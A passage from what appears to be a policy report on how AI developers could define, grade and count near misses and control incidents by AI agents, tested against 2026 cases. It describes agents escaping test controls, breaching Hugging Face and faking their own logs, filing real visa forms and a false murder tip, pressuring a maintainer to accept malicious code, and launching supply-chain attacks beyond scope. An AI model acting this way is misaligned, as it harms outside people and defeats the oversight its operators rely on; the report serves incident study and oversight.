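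The draft includes both kinds of event and records the suspected cause. It is still important to separate them in the results because they need different tests. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case began with an attacker's instruction. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database on its own initiative.

"Unknown" has to be an acceptable answer. In 113 of the registry's records, it was debatable whether the agent had acted, had been a target, or had only advised a person who then acted. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 33% of the records they classed as agent actions, but that share could have been anywhere from 27% to 42% depending on how they resolved the debatable cases. Developers should therefore publish totals with and without the uncertain cases.

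#### Results of capability tests

The list should leave out test results showing that a model can find serious flaws in software or help with a dangerous experiment. Nothing has gone wrong when a test produces the result that engineers were looking for, and including such results would penalise companies that test thoroughly. Other developers would still want to know about these results, which could be more important than a hundred blocked requests.

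Mixing demonstrations with real events makes totals hard to interpret. In the registry, 285 records came from research demonstrations or from researchers who reported a flaw responsibly. Only five of these involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202 records. The overall share of records involving real harm, 38%, mostly reflects how many records of each type Kumar and colleagues found.

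The draft includes anything unplanned that happens during a test but leaves out test results, which members of the Frontier Model Forum can already share under a separate category. For example, if engineers ask an agent to break into a practice server and it succeeds, that is a test result, but if it then tries to enter a real company's server, the attempt is an event under entry 3. Researchers can also cause harm by accident, as in one demonstration in the registry that ran code on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

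#### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

Vague thresholds leave too much to the company's judgment, but even a precise threshold can be poorly chosen. Gomez and colleagues criticise both kinds in existing law. The EU requires reports of "serious harm to a person's health" but gives developers no way to measure seriousness. California's numerical threshold for a catastrophe is easy to apply but would exclude a breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 users.

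They prefer DORA's approach, which uses several moderate thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and a cost of over €100,000. Companies could still try to stay just below these fixed numbers. A company that knows about the one-hour limit in entry 4 might restart a faulty monitor every 55 minutes. Also counting gaps shorter than an hour makes this easier to spot.

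Another option is to report an unusual rise over a company's own normal rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Gomez and colleagues recommend this for harms that have no clear beginning or end. It also suits frequent near misses. If agents normally make ten forbidden requests per 1,000 runs, and the requests are independent, only about one in 300 batches of 1,000 runs would contain 20 or more by chance. The method is much less reliable for rare events. If the normal number is one, about a quarter of batches would contain two or more. Whether near misses are frequent or rare, a company whose agents have always misbehaved would have nothing unusual to report.

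The draft uses fixed thresholds to decide which events to report and expert judgement to grade them, much as Australia does in aviation. For example, an engineer can check whether a gap lasted an hour, while specialists decide which outcome was realistic.

### What each report should record

Two existing sets of reporting fields could serve as models. The OECD's common reporting framework is meant for every kind of AI system and arranges its criteria in eight groups. Kumar and colleagues designed theirs for AI agents, arguing that general incident databases do not consistently require details such as the agent's role, its tools and whether a safeguard worked.

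| Information | OECD framework | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Title, description and date | Permanent number, source and a supporting quotation |
| Harm | Type, severity and the people affected | Whether a real person or organisation suffered the consequence |
| Context | Economic sector, data and model | Type of AI and the part of the system involved |
| Independence | The system's task and level of automation | The most independent action that the agent took during the event |
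| Cause | Mostly in the description | Who or what acted, what triggered the event and how it became public |
| Safeguards | No separate group | Which controls the source mentions, and whether the agent or attacker got past them |

The OECD's fields would help a government compare an agent's near miss with, say, a fault in a hiring system. The registry's fields are more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the same failure could happen at another company. A shared form could start with the OECD's fields for basic facts and add the registry's fields on cause and safeguards.

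Neither model can supply the facts that matter most for near misses. Public sources did not show how safeguards had performed in 390 of the registry's 487 records, or what level of access the agent's tools had in any of them. Kumar and colleagues also did not know how many runs agents had made, so they could not calculate failure rates. Developers have this information, or could collect it. A near-miss form should require them to state what stopped the event, which safeguards remained, what the agent could have reached and how many similar runs took place.

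Developers would also need to check that different people fill in the form the same way. A second reviewer checked every record in the registry but could see the first reviewer's labels, so Kumar and colleagues could not measure inter-rater agreement. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Developers could improve on this review process by having reviewers from two companies classify the same logs separately and then compare their answers.

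## Testing the list on the incidents of 2026

The six events below are a useful test of the federal definitions and the draft list because most of them have detailed public accounts. In five, an agent reached real people or systems, and the sixth took place in a simulation.

| Event | What the agent did | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face and took some private data | Nothing prevented the harm; OpenAI stopped the runs after a security alert |
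| Visa applications, May and August | An Anthropic model sent 20 incomplete applications to the US State Department | The department processed none of them |
| Police tip, July | An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | A spam filter kept it from investigators |
| Malicious code, July | An agent under test by the UK government tried to get harmful code into public software | The person in charge of the software refused it |
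| Training run, September | An OpenAI agent got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | OpenAI stopped the run |
| Simulated attacks, September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its test | The targets were simulated |

None of the six is a clear control near-miss, the federal term for an event that only came close to breaking an operator's controls. In the real cases, the agent had either already broken a control or, on another reading, stayed within its instructions. Four of the five real cases, all but the Hugging Face breach, are near misses in the ordinary sense because they did little or no known harm.

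Blocked attempts would make up most of a near-miss count, but companies rarely publish them. The closest public example is a simple, unsuccessful attack by AI agents on a US Education Department website. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the research lab Transluce recorded the attempt and thought the agents were probably linked to OpenAI.

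### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with controls set up to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents left messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the runs, and the next day its staff connected them to the breach.

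Raters would find this event easy to classify. It is a control incident under the federal definition and belongs under entry 3 of the draft list (access beyond permission). It also needs a tag for entry 2 (interference with oversight), because the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

However, the worst grade for closeness on the draft's severity scale, C, means that only chance prevented the harm, and here the harm occurred. The scale needs a grade D for events that caused the harm.

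#### The near miss in May

The more useful test is what the list would have required before the breach. OpenAI gives this sequence:

1. On 12 May, an agent left the first note for other agents.
2. On 26 May, an agent gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended.
3. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
4. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, which erased the messages.
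5. OpenAI resumed its tests. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.
6. On 11 July, agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

Entry 3 asks for an individual report whenever an attempt gets past the first safeguard. The event of 26 May would have met that condition 46 days before the agents ran code at Hugging Face. A report would have given the July responders a written account of what their colleagues had seen, though it might not have prevented the breach. The independent investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could not examine those 46 days closely. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and that they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

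#### California's decision

California did not require a report even after the breach. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so the categories that depend on physical harm did not apply. The fake log entries come closer to fitting the law's deception category, but a rater would also have to conclude that they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

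The high threshold was deliberate. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that the breach would have fallen under his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would cover near misses. But the passage Engadget quotes is about monitoring, and a company could comply with it without telling anyone what it found.

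### The training run of 20 September

The September event resembles one in late May. A Press Trust of India report, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), describes how an agent got past an internet filter during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

This is a control incident because the agent defeated a control. It falls under entry 3 of the draft list and needs an individual report because the filter did not stop the agent.

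Raters would differ on the grade. If the agent asked the chatbot a harmless question, the realistic outcome might be level 1 (damage that staff could undo). If its task gave it access to confidential files, it could have sent them outside, which suggests level 2. A rater would need to know both what the agent asked and what it could have disclosed. Under the draft's rule, the event gets a C for closeness until the company establishes which other safeguards remained.

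### Forms sent to real offices

Anthropic told an unreleased research model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer writes that when the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form on a State Department website. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the model sometimes closed the practice copy by accident. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

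Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident. Most raters would probably agree that the model went beyond its task, but they might not agree that its actions were "significant", as the federal definition requires. Anthropic said that this group of cases had minimal real-world impact. The White House's AI task force described them as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A rater who judges significance by the action would log an incident, but one who judges it by the consequences might not.

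Anthropic also disclosed an even harder case. Several of its models worked around a limit that the company had placed on some of their web tools to block unwanted actions. The models defeated an explicit control, but doing so may have had no effect.

Entry 1 of the draft list (action outside the task) does not use the word "significant". The visa applications fit the entry, and they need an individual report because the model submitted them.

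#### The police tip

The tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's account of the model's instructions. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting "anything destructive", but they "did not rule out form submissions".

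Two careful raters could disagree about whether this was a control incident. One could argue that it was not, because the model had followed its instructions: Anthropic had asked it to invent tasks and had not forbidden forms. On that view the instructions were poor, but the action was not uninstructed. The other could reply that nobody had asked for a made-up witness statement, and that the ban on destructive submissions covers false evidence in a murder case.

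Search Engine Journal reported that, based on the transcript, the model seemed to Anthropic to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. That does not settle the disagreement, because neither the federal definition nor the draft list includes intent as a criterion.

The draft list has the same weakness here. Entry 1 excludes poor work within the task, which is how the first rater would describe the tip. A better rule would count anything an agent sends to a real outside recipient, unless its instructions named that recipient or that kind of message. A reviewer could check this against the instructions without deciding what "destructive" means.

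By contrast, raters should agree about another Anthropic test, in which the same model was explicitly told to stop before the final step of a form. It submitted the form several times because it wrongly predicted that a further confirmation page would follow. The submissions were mistakes, but they still violated the instruction.

#### Was it a safeguard or luck?

The draft list grades closeness by what else would have prevented harm. For the police tip, this is uncertain. According to The Pulse of NH, officials did not explain why the filter had marked the tip as spam. The model had left the name and contact fields blank. If the filter reacted to the blank fields, a tip with an invented name might have reached a detective. Under the draft's rule, the event is a C until someone establishes why the filter caught the tip.

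The visa applications raise a similar problem. Staff would presumably reject another incomplete application, so one rater might treat the completeness check as a safeguard and choose B. Another might choose C because the model could have completed the form, and then the check would not have helped.

Level 2 of the outcome scale is also too narrow. It covers the loss of other people's data, money or services, but not a false lead in a murder investigation. It should cover any harm to outsiders that falls short of level 3.

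### Malicious code, real and simulated

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

Across ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

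Most raters would call this a control incident that broke an implicit limit. The agent had not escaped from its test environment, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone, but a request to solve an exercise does not imply permission to deceive a stranger. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe that the exercise had no solution within its scope, so a rater could argue that those agents were following bad instructions. But AISI notes that some agents behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

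Raters would be less likely to agree on how close the incident came to harm. Reviewing proposed changes is a maintainer's normal job, which suggests a rating of B. But AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier. A rater who doubts that the next maintainer would resist the same pressure would choose C.

The case also shows that the draft list lacks a rule on who reports. AISI ran the agents, while Anthropic and OpenAI developed the models. OpenAI has published an account of the two actions by its model GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone adding up public disclosures could count those actions twice. The organisation running the agent should file the report, and the developer should refer to it.

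#### The simulation

AISI later tested whether OpenAI's models would behave similarly on a simulated internet, again with the filters switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 completed none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Astra still occasionally completed them after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

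Raters could defend three answers under the federal definition. Astra went beyond its explicit limits, so this could be a control incident. No real control failed, so it could also fall outside the definition. Finally, AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, so it could be evidence of a foreseeable risk, which would make it a near-miss.

Raters could also disagree about whether Astra had permission to attack. It often asked first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. A strict rater would say that nobody had approved the attack, while a lenient one would say that the operator had left the decision to Astra.

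The draft list excludes the simulated attacks because they resulted from a planned test. AISI says the main limitation of these results is that the model may have known it was in a simulation. AISI also found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing models, so a detailed report on the rejected code could help another developer build a similar test.

### How the six events compare

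| Event | Federal definition | Draft list | Main point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Control incident | Entry 3, with a tag for entry 2; needs the new grade D | How many events to count |
| Visa applications | Probably a control incident | Entry 1, individual report, B2 or C2 | Whether the action was "significant" |
| Police tip | Control incident or nothing | Entry 1 under the revised rule, individual report, C2 | Whether the instructions allowed it |
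| Malicious code | Control incident | Entry 1, individual report, B2 or C2 | Whether the maintainer's refusal was a dependable safeguard |
| Training run | Control incident | Entry 3, individual report, C1 or C2 | What the agent could have disclosed |
| Simulated attacks | Control incident, near-miss or nothing | Excluded as a test result | Whether a simulated control counts |

The level 2 grades for the visa applications and the police tip use the broader wording suggested above. With these changes, the draft list makes it clear whether to report each event. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the grades, which matters less because specialists can review them later.

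### Measuring whether raters agree

One person's classification of six events cannot show whether a definition works. Developers would need several people to classify many events separately.

Suppose that two raters from different companies read the same 100 invented events and decide whether each is a near miss.

| | Rater B: near miss | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: near miss** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
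| **Rater A: no** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 events, so their raw agreement is 0.80. They would agree on some events by chance. Each rater says "near miss" for 30% of events and "no" for 70%. If they gave those answers at random, they would both say "near miss" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of events and both say "no" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so their chance agreement is 0.58.

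Cohen's kappa (κ), a common measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

That is too low for a shared count. At least one rater saw a near miss in 40 events, but both did in only 20. If their companies had both logged these 100 events, each would report 30 near misses. The totals would match, but a third of each company's reports would describe events that the other had left out.

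With a sample of 100 events, this kappa also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.34 to 0.71. With 400 events and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 0.43 and 0.62.

Kappa depends on how common near misses are in the sample. Suppose that both raters say "near miss" for two events, both say "no" for 78, and each says "near miss" for ten that the other rejects. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but kappa falls to 0.05. Real logs consist almost entirely of uneventful runs, so two raters could agree on nearly all of them while disagreeing about every event that either one calls a near miss. Developers should choose a sample with plenty of near misses and publish all four counts along with kappa.

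The sample should also include cases as hard to classify as the police tip. If it contained only blocked logins and plainly harmless runs, kappa would be high and the companies would learn little about their definition.

The disagreements are the most useful result because they show which words to change. Suppose that a clearer rule on outside recipients settles ten of the 20 disputed events, including five that each rater alone had called a near miss, and that half of the ten are settled as near misses. Both raters then say "near miss" for 25 events and "no" for 65, and each alone says "near miss" for five. Kappa rises to 0.76. The organisers should confirm the improvement on new events, since the raters may remember the old ones. They would also need to test separately whether raters can find events in raw logs, because finding events caused most of the disagreement in the Malmö traffic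 study.

### Why most alarms would be false

Nobody can read the logs of a million agent runs, so companies rely on automatic monitors to pick out the runs people should check. Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the events it is meant to detect are rare.

Suppose 100 of a million runs contain a near miss. The monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs.

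| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| No near miss | 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,090 | about 998,910 |

Only about one flag in 12 is a real near miss. At ten minutes each, checking all the flags would take one person about 180 hours, or more than four working weeks. A company that reported flags without checking them would overstate its number of near misses elevenfold.

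Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few near misses. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.01% of runs instead of 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and almost half of the flags would be real. If it caught every near miss but still wrongly flagged 0.1% of runs, the share of flags that were real would rise only from 8% to 9%.

Another option is to run a second check on the flagged runs. If it kept 90% of the real near misses and 1% of the false alarms, it would leave 81 real near misses and about ten false alarms, which a person could review in two days. However, the two checks together would miss 19 near misses instead of ten. That may be acceptable for frequent, minor events, but not for attempts to switch off a monitor.

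Companies should therefore report the number of confirmed near misses and an estimate of the share that their monitor catches. With 90 confirmed events and a catch rate of 90%, the best estimate of the true number is 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100. Companies can measure the catch rate by planting known events in the logs and counting how many the monitor finds, although the monitor may do worse on kinds of behaviour nobody thought to plant.

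### What a count leaves out

#### The number and type of runs

AISI's figures show why a count needs a denominator, such as the number of runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Those actions came from nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 with Sol (3%). Runs are a better basis for comparison than actions, because one persistent agent can take many actions. But 35 runs is a small sample, so the true rate for Sol could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 15%.

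The type of task matters as much as the number of runs. OpenAI tested its models in a simulation based on work its staff had given its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks (0.6 per 1,000), compared with 73 for Sol (1.3 per 1,000). Astra looks about twice as safe by that measure, but in AISI's simulation it completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

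Both results could be right, because they measure different things. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra was better aligned, though it acknowledged that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A combined total for either model would mostly reflect how many tasks of each type that model had attempted.

Impossible tasks can have an especially large effect on the number of near misses. OpenAI found that before the breach its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A company that dropped such tasks could have far fewer near misses without changing its models.

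Incident counts also depend on what agents can access. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations after its October disclosures. Its agents should now send fewer forms to real offices, even if they are just as inclined to send them. Readers need the number of runs with internet access to tell whether that inclination has changed.

#### Better monitors find more

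A company that improves its monitoring will usually report more near misses. Suppose its agents cause 200 near misses in the first half of a year and its monitor catches half of them, so it reports 100. In the second half, the company makes its agents safer and the true number falls to 150, but a new monitor catches 90% of them. The company now reports 135 near misses, 35% more than before, even though the true number fell by 25%.

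After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved, and then reviewed earlier runs. AISI is also auditing past evaluations. New monitors may detect events that the old ones missed, which could look like a sudden deterioration. For a fair comparison, a company can run the new monitor on old logs and publish both results.

#### Late detection makes recent months look safer

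| Event | Began | Detected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI agents' internet access | 26 May | 19 July | 54 days, although one team had noticed signs in late May |
| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | Roughly one to five months |

AISI found its case quickly because the agent's network traffic looked unusual. A form sent through an ordinary website stands out less. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that conventional monitoring may miss unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov.

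Outsiders often learn of incidents even later. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, nine days after finding it and 81 days after the model sent it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an agent broke into a government portal for health statistics, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Organisations typically keep such logs for only 90 days.

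These delays distort trends. Suppose that agents cause 20 near misses every month. The company finds a quarter of them in the month they happen and another quarter in each of the next three months. At the end of October, its records would look like this:

| Month of the event | Actual near misses | Found by 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| July | 20 | 20 |
| August | 20 | 15 |
| September | 20 | 10 |
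| October | 20 | 5 |

The number of near misses seems to have fallen by three quarters since July, although nothing has changed. Companies can avoid this mistake by recording when each event happened and when it was detected. They can then compare months after allowing the same time for detection, for example the July events they knew about by the end of July with the October events they knew about by the end of October. In this example, both figures are five.

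### About 30 incidents, or more than 80

Estimates of how many incidents occurred in 2026 differ widely. The Mitiga executive whose TechRadar article gives a count of roughly 30 disclosures between July and October puts his own tally of company reports and documented cases at probably over 80. He does not publish a list or a counting rule, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from additional events and how much from dividing the same events into more incidents.

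The counting rule alone could explain a difference of that size. Three of the events above produce very different totals depending on the unit.

| Event | Counted as disclosures | Counted as separate actions |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking exercise | 1 | 19 |
| Visa applications | 1 | 20 |
| Police tip | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 40 |

The Hugging Face breach would widen the gap much further. It is one disclosure, but Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. A report under the draft list would include both figures.

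A broader definition would also cover incidents in ordinary business use. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 65% of companies reported at least one agent-related incident that led to data exposure, disruption or financial loss, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. That figure counts companies instead of events. In May, for example, an agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a software company. Its chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands. A tally of frontier developers' tests would leave this event out, even though it did more damage than most of the events the tally would include.

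## Whether competing developers could agree on the list

Developers who compete for customers, staff and investors would have to adopt a common list voluntarily or accept a law imposing one. They could agree to four different degrees, ranging from the easiest to the hardest to reach.

| Degree | What the companies agree on | Example: an agent tries a login that nobody gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | What the terms mean | All of them call a blocked attempt a near miss |
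| Shared list | Which events to record | All of them record every such attempt |
| Shared thresholds | When an event needs its own report | All of them report an attempt that gets past the first safeguard |
| Comparable published counts | Figures that outsiders can set side by side | All of them publish attempts per 1,000 runs on similar tasks |

Oil companies, nuclear operators, banks and makers of self-driving cars have all faced the same choice.

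### What oil companies standardised

After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, wanted better warning signs of a catastrophe. It asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard together. API published the result in April 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (Keim, 2012) explains its four tiers.

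| Tier | What it covers | Who defines the events | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with greater consequences | The standard | Required |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | The standard | Required |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a process that exceeds its safe operating limits | Each company or site | Optional |
| 4 | Operating discipline, such as whether staff complete inspections and training on time | Each company or site | Optional |

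A release belongs in Tier 1 or 2 if it hurts people, damages property, affects the community or exceeds a threshold quantity. A large leak that drifts away harmlessly therefore counts, even though it is a near miss in the ordinary sense. Oil companies agreed on thresholds for near misses in which material escaped, but left each site to define those in which a safeguard contained it. *Process Safety Metrics v4.1*, a CCPS guide for the chemical industry, calls the Tier 3 measures "near miss" indicators.

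Keim made the split because plants differ too much. Some only blend liquids, while others run violent reactions at extreme temperatures and pressures. Each needs its own barriers, so it is hard to compare how often a safety valve opens at one plant with how often one opens at another.

This argument partly applies to AI developers. Their gateways and logs are probably more alike than a blending tank and a reactor, but their settings differ. A company that lets its agents visit only 50 websites will block far more requests than one that allows the whole internet, even if the agents behave identically. Like the oil companies, developers could first standardise the events in which an agent got past a boundary, whether or not it caused harm. They could keep counts of blocked attempts private until they had compared settings.

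If developers agreed to report only the more serious incidents, they would lose much of the early warning. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* criticised RP 754 for leaving out leaks that stayed small because the control systems worked. It also warned that Tier 1 and 2 events, the most serious, would be too rare to measure safety at a single site, and probably at many companies. A site that expects one such event a year has a 37% chance of having none and a 26% chance of having two or more, so its managers could learn little from a change from one year to the next.

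Tiers 3 and 4 were still for internal use when API released the fourth edition of its standard in August 2026, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *API Publishes Fourth Edition of Process Safety Performance Indicators Standard* (2026).

Even the agreed tiers took years to produce public figures. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics v3.2* explains that the definitions behind RP 754 first appeared in December 2007. By 2011, 21 companies with 91% of US refining capacity were sending data to API, which converted events into a rate:

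rate = number of events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, which represents 100 people working for a year. A refinery with two events in two million hours has a rate of 0.2, and one with a single event in 500,000 hours has a rate of 0.4. Early data showed that companies needed help with the definitions, and API posted at least 25 clarifications. It planned to publish industry totals for 2012, company results without names for 2013 and named results for 2014. AI developers could follow the same order, which would give them time to correct their counting before anyone ranks them.

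#### The union's withdrawal

The United Steelworkers left the drafting committee in August 2009. According to *USW withdraws from refinery safety talks with API* (Dittrick, 2009), the union complained that 22 oil companies had one vote each, while workers' representatives had three in all. The union also wanted refineries to report every safety failure publicly, so that people living nearby would know. API replied that the union was trying to silence other members of the committee with demands that served its national bargaining strategy.

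The Chemical Safety Board largely agreed with the union about the balance of votes. It found that industry representatives had dominated the committee even before the union left, and that the committee had no statisticians and very few experts from industries such as nuclear power. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the board still closed its request to API, but acknowledged that the committee had never included the range of groups the board had asked for.

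Companies can therefore complete a standard without their critics, and may do so faster. But this committee kept private most of the near-miss data that the union wanted made public.

### Why nuclear operators opened their plants to one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 endangered the business of every company that ran a reactor. By December, US utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator of a US commercial reactor is a member. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. INPO also studies faults and near misses and sends the lessons to its members.

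The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The utilities feared that a second accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. The Price-Anderson Act also makes them liable for one another. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all US reactors must contribute, currently up to about $166 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Chief executives hear about the grades at an annual meeting, in front of their peers.

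This system also relied on a regulator that could close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility a blunt letter, and the utility's top executives left in 1988. Pressure from other companies seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

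The NRC publishes counts of one kind of near miss at each nuclear plant, the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. Like a blocked request, a shutdown often means that a safeguard worked. The counts are comparable across plants because nobody can overlook a reactor that has stopped, operators have a legal duty to report it, and NRC inspectors work at every plant.

AI developers lack most of these pressures. US utilities in 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility that helped another did not risk losing customers to it. No law makes one AI company pay for another's accident, and no US agency inspects AI developers' logs every day. But developers share the political consequences of an accident, as they found in 2026 when incidents at a few companies led the White House to make demands of all of them.

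### How banks share losses without names

Banks compete directly but still share data about their operational losses, such as those from fraud, failed computer systems and mistaken payments. Twelve banks founded the ORX association in 2002 to pool these records. Members report losses of €20,000 or more, using common categories. ORX removes the banks' names and returns the combined data to members, who must contribute to receive it.

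Regulators gave the banks another reason to take part. Basel II, a set of international rules published in 2004, let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses. The models had to use data from outside the bank as well as its own, and ORX could supply the outside data.

Direct rivals can agree on wording, a list and a threshold, as the banks in ORX have done. ORX's threshold works because every bank measures losses in money. AI near misses have no common unit, and even in banking, a near miss that cost nothing would fall below the €20,000 threshold.

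It is also harder to hide who sent a report in a small group. ORX has about 100 members, while an exchange among frontier developers might have five or six. If a report described an unusual tool or a new type of agent, engineers at the other companies could often guess who sent it. Banks can model risk using only the size and type of each loss, but an engineer fixing a gateway needs to know how the agent got past it.

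### Why counts of self-driving takeovers misled people

California published counts of self-driving car "disengagements" before companies had agreed on what to count as one. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing these cars to report each time the technology failed or safe operation required the human test driver to take over immediately.

Companies had to decide for themselves which driver takeovers had been necessary for safety. Google used simulations to work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. A company that told its drivers to take over early, or tested on crowded streets, could report more disengagements than a less careful rival.

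| Company and year | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2018 | 18,093 | 88 | 206 |
| Baidu, 2019 | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo, 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | about 13,200 |

On these figures, Baidu improved almost 90-fold in a year and overtook Waymo, Google's former self-driving project. The reports did not show whether Baidu's cars had improved that much or whether the company had changed its routes or its way of counting. Six events are also too few to support the ranking, because the 95% confidence interval for Baidu's 2019 figure, about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, includes Waymo's figure. Waymo and another developer, Cruise, both criticised the measure in early 2020.

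Regulators have since shifted reporting towards events that are easier to identify. In 2021, the US road safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In 2025, the California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on more specific events, including system failures that affect driving, vehicles stranded in the road and hard braking.

The federal definition of an AI control incident would cause the same difficulty if agencies published counts now. Companies can interpret "significant" as freely as carmakers interpreted "safe operation", and a company that counted more events as significant would look more dangerous than its competitors.

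### The incentive problem with five companies

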